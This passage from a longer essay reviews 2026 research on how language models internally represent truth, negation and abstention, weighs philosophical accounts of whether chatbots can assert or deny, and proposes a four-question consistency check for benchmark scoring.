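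Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that this picture depends on which layer, or stage of processing, is examined. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on affirmative statements classified negated ones almost perfectly backwards. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with "not" accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. Their shares were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and by the middle layers the general direction was dominant. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding captured a transitional stage. In later layers, the model represents "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as true in much the same way as "The city of Paris is in France". Frege and the bilateralists would both expect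 this, because they agree that negation belongs to the content of a claim.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether models represent truth and falsehood as opposite ends of a single scale. If they did, the directions for "true" and "false" would point in exactly opposite ways, and the effective rank of the pair, a measure of how many independent directions it contains, would be close to 1. The effective rank averaged 1.93 out of a possible 2 across the 16 open models. They conclude that the models represent truth and falsehood as related but not opposite.

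The design of the probes may explain much of this result. Each probe separated one kind of statement from the other two, so the direction for "true" points away from the "neither" statements as well as the false ones. If true, false and "neither" statements formed three equally spaced clusters, the directions for "true" and "false" would be 120 degrees apart instead of 180. That gives an effective rank of 1.93 on the usual definition, even though the arrangement is symmetric between truth and falsehood. The figure may therefore show only that the "neither" statements differ from the rest, perhaps just because of their invented names.

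Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these statements need further checking as stand-ins for unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent claims. A more informative test would include claims about obscure real people and famous pen names. A signal for unfamiliarity should appear for claims about the obscure people, and a signal for truth-value gaps for claims about the pen names.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. When classifying the same statements in a multiple-choice question, the models tended to overuse one label. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, overused "false".

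*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between a model's internal signal and its answer. In the main experiment, models answered questions and then judged their own answers. Some instructions asked "Is the proposed answer correct?", others asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", and a third kind reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No", so that "No" meant correct. Jang, Lee and colleagues tested how well a probe could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

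The probe scored 0.815 with the ordinary question but only 0.650 when the question asked whether the answer was incorrect. The researchers compared the activations for the same answer under different instructions and found that they differed in a few directions. Removing these directions from the probe raised its score with "incorrect" to 0.802. Halfway through the models' layers, the original probe had worked equally well with both questions, so the disruption arose in later layers.

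The model's answers to the two questions sometimes contradicted each other. The corrected probe, trained to predict the answer to the ordinary question, still predicted that answer with a score of 0.953 when given the activations for the negated question. A "no" to "Is it correct?" and a "yes" to "Is it incorrect?" thus seem to start from the same internal judgement, which the model later converts into a word, sometimes wrongly.

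This counts against the idea that a model's "yes" and "no" come from two unrelated mechanisms, but it does not favour Frege over the bilateralists. On Incurvati and Smith's rough account, assertion and denial express high and low confidence in the same content, so one judgement could underlie both. Every item had a right answer, and the models had no option to abstain.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied abstention in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model answerable and unanswerable questions and, before it wrote anything, compared its score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "I don't know". In 97.6 per cent of cases, the higher score correctly predicted whether the full reply would answer or abstain. The models leaned towards answering 27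 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

To find which components made the model answer or abstain, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable switch to each one. They trained the switches to favour answers on answerable questions and abstentions on unanswerable ones, then separately pushed all of them towards open and all of them towards closed. Components whose switches resisted this pressure formed the "commit–abstain circuit", typically about 5 per cent of the total. The components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, which were often too weak to change the outcome. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but the models still answered some unanswerable ones even when the abstaining components were amplified a thousandfold.

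Nguyen and colleagues counted both "Yes" and "No" as ways to begin an answer. Their circuit therefore separates answering from abstaining, but it cannot show whether the model processes "no" more like "yes" or more like "I don't know". Repeating the experiment with yes-or-no questions could show whether the components that promote "no" overlap with those that promote abstention. A large overlap would support the suspicion that models sometimes answer "no" because they lack information.

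### Whether a model can assert or deny

Even a model that has a stable internal judgement and answers consistently might not be performing speech acts. A thermometer reliably indicates the temperature without asserting anything. Philosophers have mostly discussed whether language models can assert, but their accounts of assertion also have consequences for denial and abstention.

On Paul Grice's account, a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. A speaker who denies a claim presumably intends the hearer to reject it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that on such theories the outputs of current chatbots are literally meaningless, because chatbots have no communicative intentions. Nor do chatbots follow conventions, if following one requires being able to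 do otherwise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach the same conclusion on the grounds that the models lack suitable intentions.

If they are right, a model can neither assert nor deny. Whether it can abstain depends on the definition. If abstaining only means doing neither, a model always abstains, as any inanimate object does. If it means having the attitude of suspended judgement, a model whose outputs express no attitudes cannot express that one either.

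Mallory thinks that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character that speaks. They are not deluded, and they can learn real information from the game. Someone can learn where the town of Crotone is by being told that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot, without believing that Italy is a boot. On this view, a chatbot's "no" could be a denial within the game, and a benchmark would measure how well the character's answers match the world. Williams and Bayne (2024) object in *Chatting with Bots* that this view treats a chatbot as just a better prop than a calculator, although chatbots seem to come much closer than calculators to using language as people do.

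Other philosophers explain assertion as a commitment. Someone who asserts a claim takes on obligations, such as defending it against reasonable challenges, not contradicting it and withdrawing it if it proves unsupported. Likewise, someone who denies that X was born in 1931 ought not to rely on that date later, and should respond if shown a birth certificate with that date. Abstaining creates no such obligations about the claim. But "I don't know" is an assertion about the speaker, so a speaker who gives a confident answer a minute later should be able to explain the change.

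Williams and Bayne point out that advanced chatbots already behave much as this account requires, because they defend, explain and retract what they say, but it is less clear who has the obligations. One proposal is that a chatbot speaks as a proxy for a person or company. Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and remains responsible for what she says in the shop. But nobody at the company decided what the chatbot would answer about X. Also, a proxy with enough freedom to choose its own words seems to make its own assertions, so it needs the abilities that the proposal was meant to do without. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people cannot make sense of these conversations without holding the chatbot itself responsible, so they must either broaden the notion of responsibility or accept that chatbots do not really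 speak.

On accounts that define assertion by a norm, such as Williamson's knowledge rule, a speaker can assert something only if the norm applies to them. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, infer that a speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it interacts with must be able to sanction it. Models trained only to predict text do not meet the first requirement. Models trained further for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that they cannot be sanctioned.

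As Williams and Bayne explain Butlin and Viebahn's argument, a speaker can be sanctioned only if others keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human feedback may make a model sensitive to their assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current model, since this would probably require consciousness or caring about something. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions but doesn't assert anything.

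The same argument applies to denial. A benchmark that deducts three points for a false "no" does not punish the model, because the points matter only to its developers. If they use the score in training, the model's later answers may change, but a thermometer's readings also change when someone adjusts it. A speaker without knowledge obeys Williamson's rule by abstaining, but a system to which the rule does not apply cannot obey it by answering "I don't know".

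In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that such accounts may be too closely tied to human speakers, and that philosophers should develop a more abstract notion of assertion for machines. Williams and Bayne are sceptical, partly because nobody has yet worked out a revised theory and shown that it improves on existing ones. They propose instead that chatbots make "proto-assertions". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day has only a partial grasp of words, of other people's beliefs and of the norms of conversation. Williams and Bayne say the child is on the way to asserting, without deciding whether the answer is an assertion. Chatbots have a different mixture of the same abilities, including internal states that resemble beliefs in some respects.

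On the other accounts, a system that fails the test for assertion also fails it for denial, so either both "yes" and "no" qualify as speech acts or neither does. If speech acts come in degrees, though, a model could be closer to asserting than to denying. For example, it might keep its "yes" when the question is reworded or the answer is challenged, while its "no" depends on the question's form.

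### What a benchmark needs

A benchmark designer can reply that none of this matters for scoring, as long as a model has stable dispositions to answer. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers a similar reply, that a model's outputs can be called "quasi-assertions" if they lack the beliefs and intentions behind human assertions. A computer's announcement over an airport loudspeaker informs passengers just as an employee's does. On this approach, a model "denies" a claim if it reliably rejects it across a range of wordings and contexts. Allen and colleagues take a similar position when they treat models as aggregators of linguistic patterns.

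This reply works well for accuracy, coverage and calibration, which depend only on how answers relate to facts. It works less well for honesty, because MASK defines a lie as requiring a belief and an intention. It also leaves open who is responsible for harm from a false answer.

It also doesn't justify treating every "no" as a denial, because the designer now has to show that the disposition exists. Stable answers aren't enough to show this, since a model that says "no" to everything is perfectly stable. When the wording changes, the model's answers must still depend on the claim.

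### Four questions about one claim

An evaluator can test this by asking four questions in separate conversations:

1. Is it true that X was born in 1931?
2. Is it false that X was born in 1931?
3. Is it true that X was not born in 1931?
4. Is it false that X was not born in 1931?

Several patterns of answers fit both a view about the claim and a habit of wording.

| Answers to 1, 2, 3 and 4 | As a view about the claim | As a habit |
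|---|---|---|
| yes, no, no, yes | assertion | no simple habit |
| no, yes, yes, no | strong denial | no simple habit |
| no, no, no, no | rejection of both the claim and its negation | always answering "no" |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | the claim is both true and false | always answering "yes" |
| no, yes, no, yes | neither the claim nor its negation is true, with "false" used loosely | ignoring "not" |
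| no, no, yes, yes | none | ignoring the difference between "true" and "false" |

The pattern for strong denial is good evidence because it has two of each answer, with one "yes" and one "no" to the questions containing "true", and the same for those containing "not". A model that favoured one word, or failed to register "false" or "not", would upset this balance. But a model that answered at random would produce one of the first two patterns one time in eight, so the evaluator needs many claims. Some of them should be true, to check that the pattern reverses for them.

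If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of answering "yes" to the four questions, and "no" is the only alternative, two numbers summarise the result:

- stance = (p₁ − p₂ − p₃ + p₄)/2
- preference for "yes" = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/2 − 1

Both run from −1 to 1. Consider two invented models.

| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Stance | Preference for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.80 | 0 |
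| Model F | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.75 |

Both models answer "no" to the first question 90 per cent of the time, so an ordinary benchmark would give them the same average score, but only Model E's other answers support reading that "no" as a denial.

A weaker consistency test would not detect the difference. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) defines a violation as the amount by which the sum of the probabilities of affirming a claim and affirming its negation exceeds 1. For questions 1 and 3, the sum is 1.0 for Model E and 0.2 for Model F, so neither model violates the rule. The paper notes that a model that affirms very little passes such a test automatically, and therefore treats the sum as a separate measure.

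Errors with "not" can also produce misleading patterns. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" When a model had correctly answered the question without "not", it repeated that answer, such as "Madrid", in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. The rate was 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated the answer more often when they had been more confident in it. In the open models whose internals the researchers examined, negation weakened the original answer and strengthened a favourite alternative, but the model still gave the original answer if it was strong enough.

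These questions are strange, so a model might treat "not" as a mistake. If it ignored the word in the four-question check, a strong denial would turn into "no, yes, no, yes". That pattern resembles the results of Nakshbandi and colleagues, whose models often called both a sentence about a mixed group and its negation "False". Before treating the pattern as a view about truth-value gaps, an evaluator should check that the model handles "not" correctly in ordinary claims about the same subject.

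Four "no" answers are as ambiguous as two, since a truth-value gap, ignorance or a preference for "no" could still explain them. Obviously true claims would reveal a general habit of answering "no", but not a habit that appears only when the model lacks knowledge. The comparison should therefore also include claims about obscure people whose birth years the evaluator has checked. If the model gives four "no" answers about these people too, its answers about X probably reflect unfamiliarity.

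The evaluator could also ask whether the claim about X is neither true nor false. A model that recognises the gap should answer "yes", while one that merely favours "no" should not. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to affirm whatever a question proposed, so the evaluator should ask the same question about ordinary claims. Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters and swapping the letters' meanings, as Huang did, would show whether a model prefers the word or the verdict.

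Asking all four questions in one conversation would instead test whether the model keeps to its earlier answers, which is closer to what commitment accounts require. A model that has answered "no" to the first question should stand by that answer in the next three. But it might stay consistent by copying its earlier answers, including a mistaken one, so separate conversations are better for finding out whether it has a stable disposition.

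If "I don't know" is also an option, a model with no information about X should choose it all four times. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) uses the corresponding rule for three labels, where negating a claim swaps "true" and "false" but leaves "unknown" unchanged.

With this option, the check can distinguish a weak rejection from a simple preference for "no". The pen-name scoring example has probabilities of 0.1 for "true", 0.3 for "false" and 0.6 for "neither", and a penalty of three points. The model should answer "no" to questions 1 and 4, where "no" is 90 per cent likely to be right. It should answer "I don't know" to questions 2 and 3, where "no" is only 70 per cent likely to be right, below the 75 per cent threshold. The pattern "no, don't know, don't know, no" would show that the model rejects the claim without accepting its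 negation.

Strong denial gives no such evidence for a separate act of denial, because Frege and Rumfitt both predict the answers "no, yes, yes, no" for it. The check can still show whether a model's "yes" and "no" are equally dependable. Suppose a model answers "yes" to question 1 for 100 claims and completes the pattern for assertion on 90 of them, but answers "no" for another 100 and completes the pattern for strong denial on only 60. Its "yes" would usually express a verdict on the claim, but a scorer would need more evidence before recording the other 40 "no" answers as strong denials.
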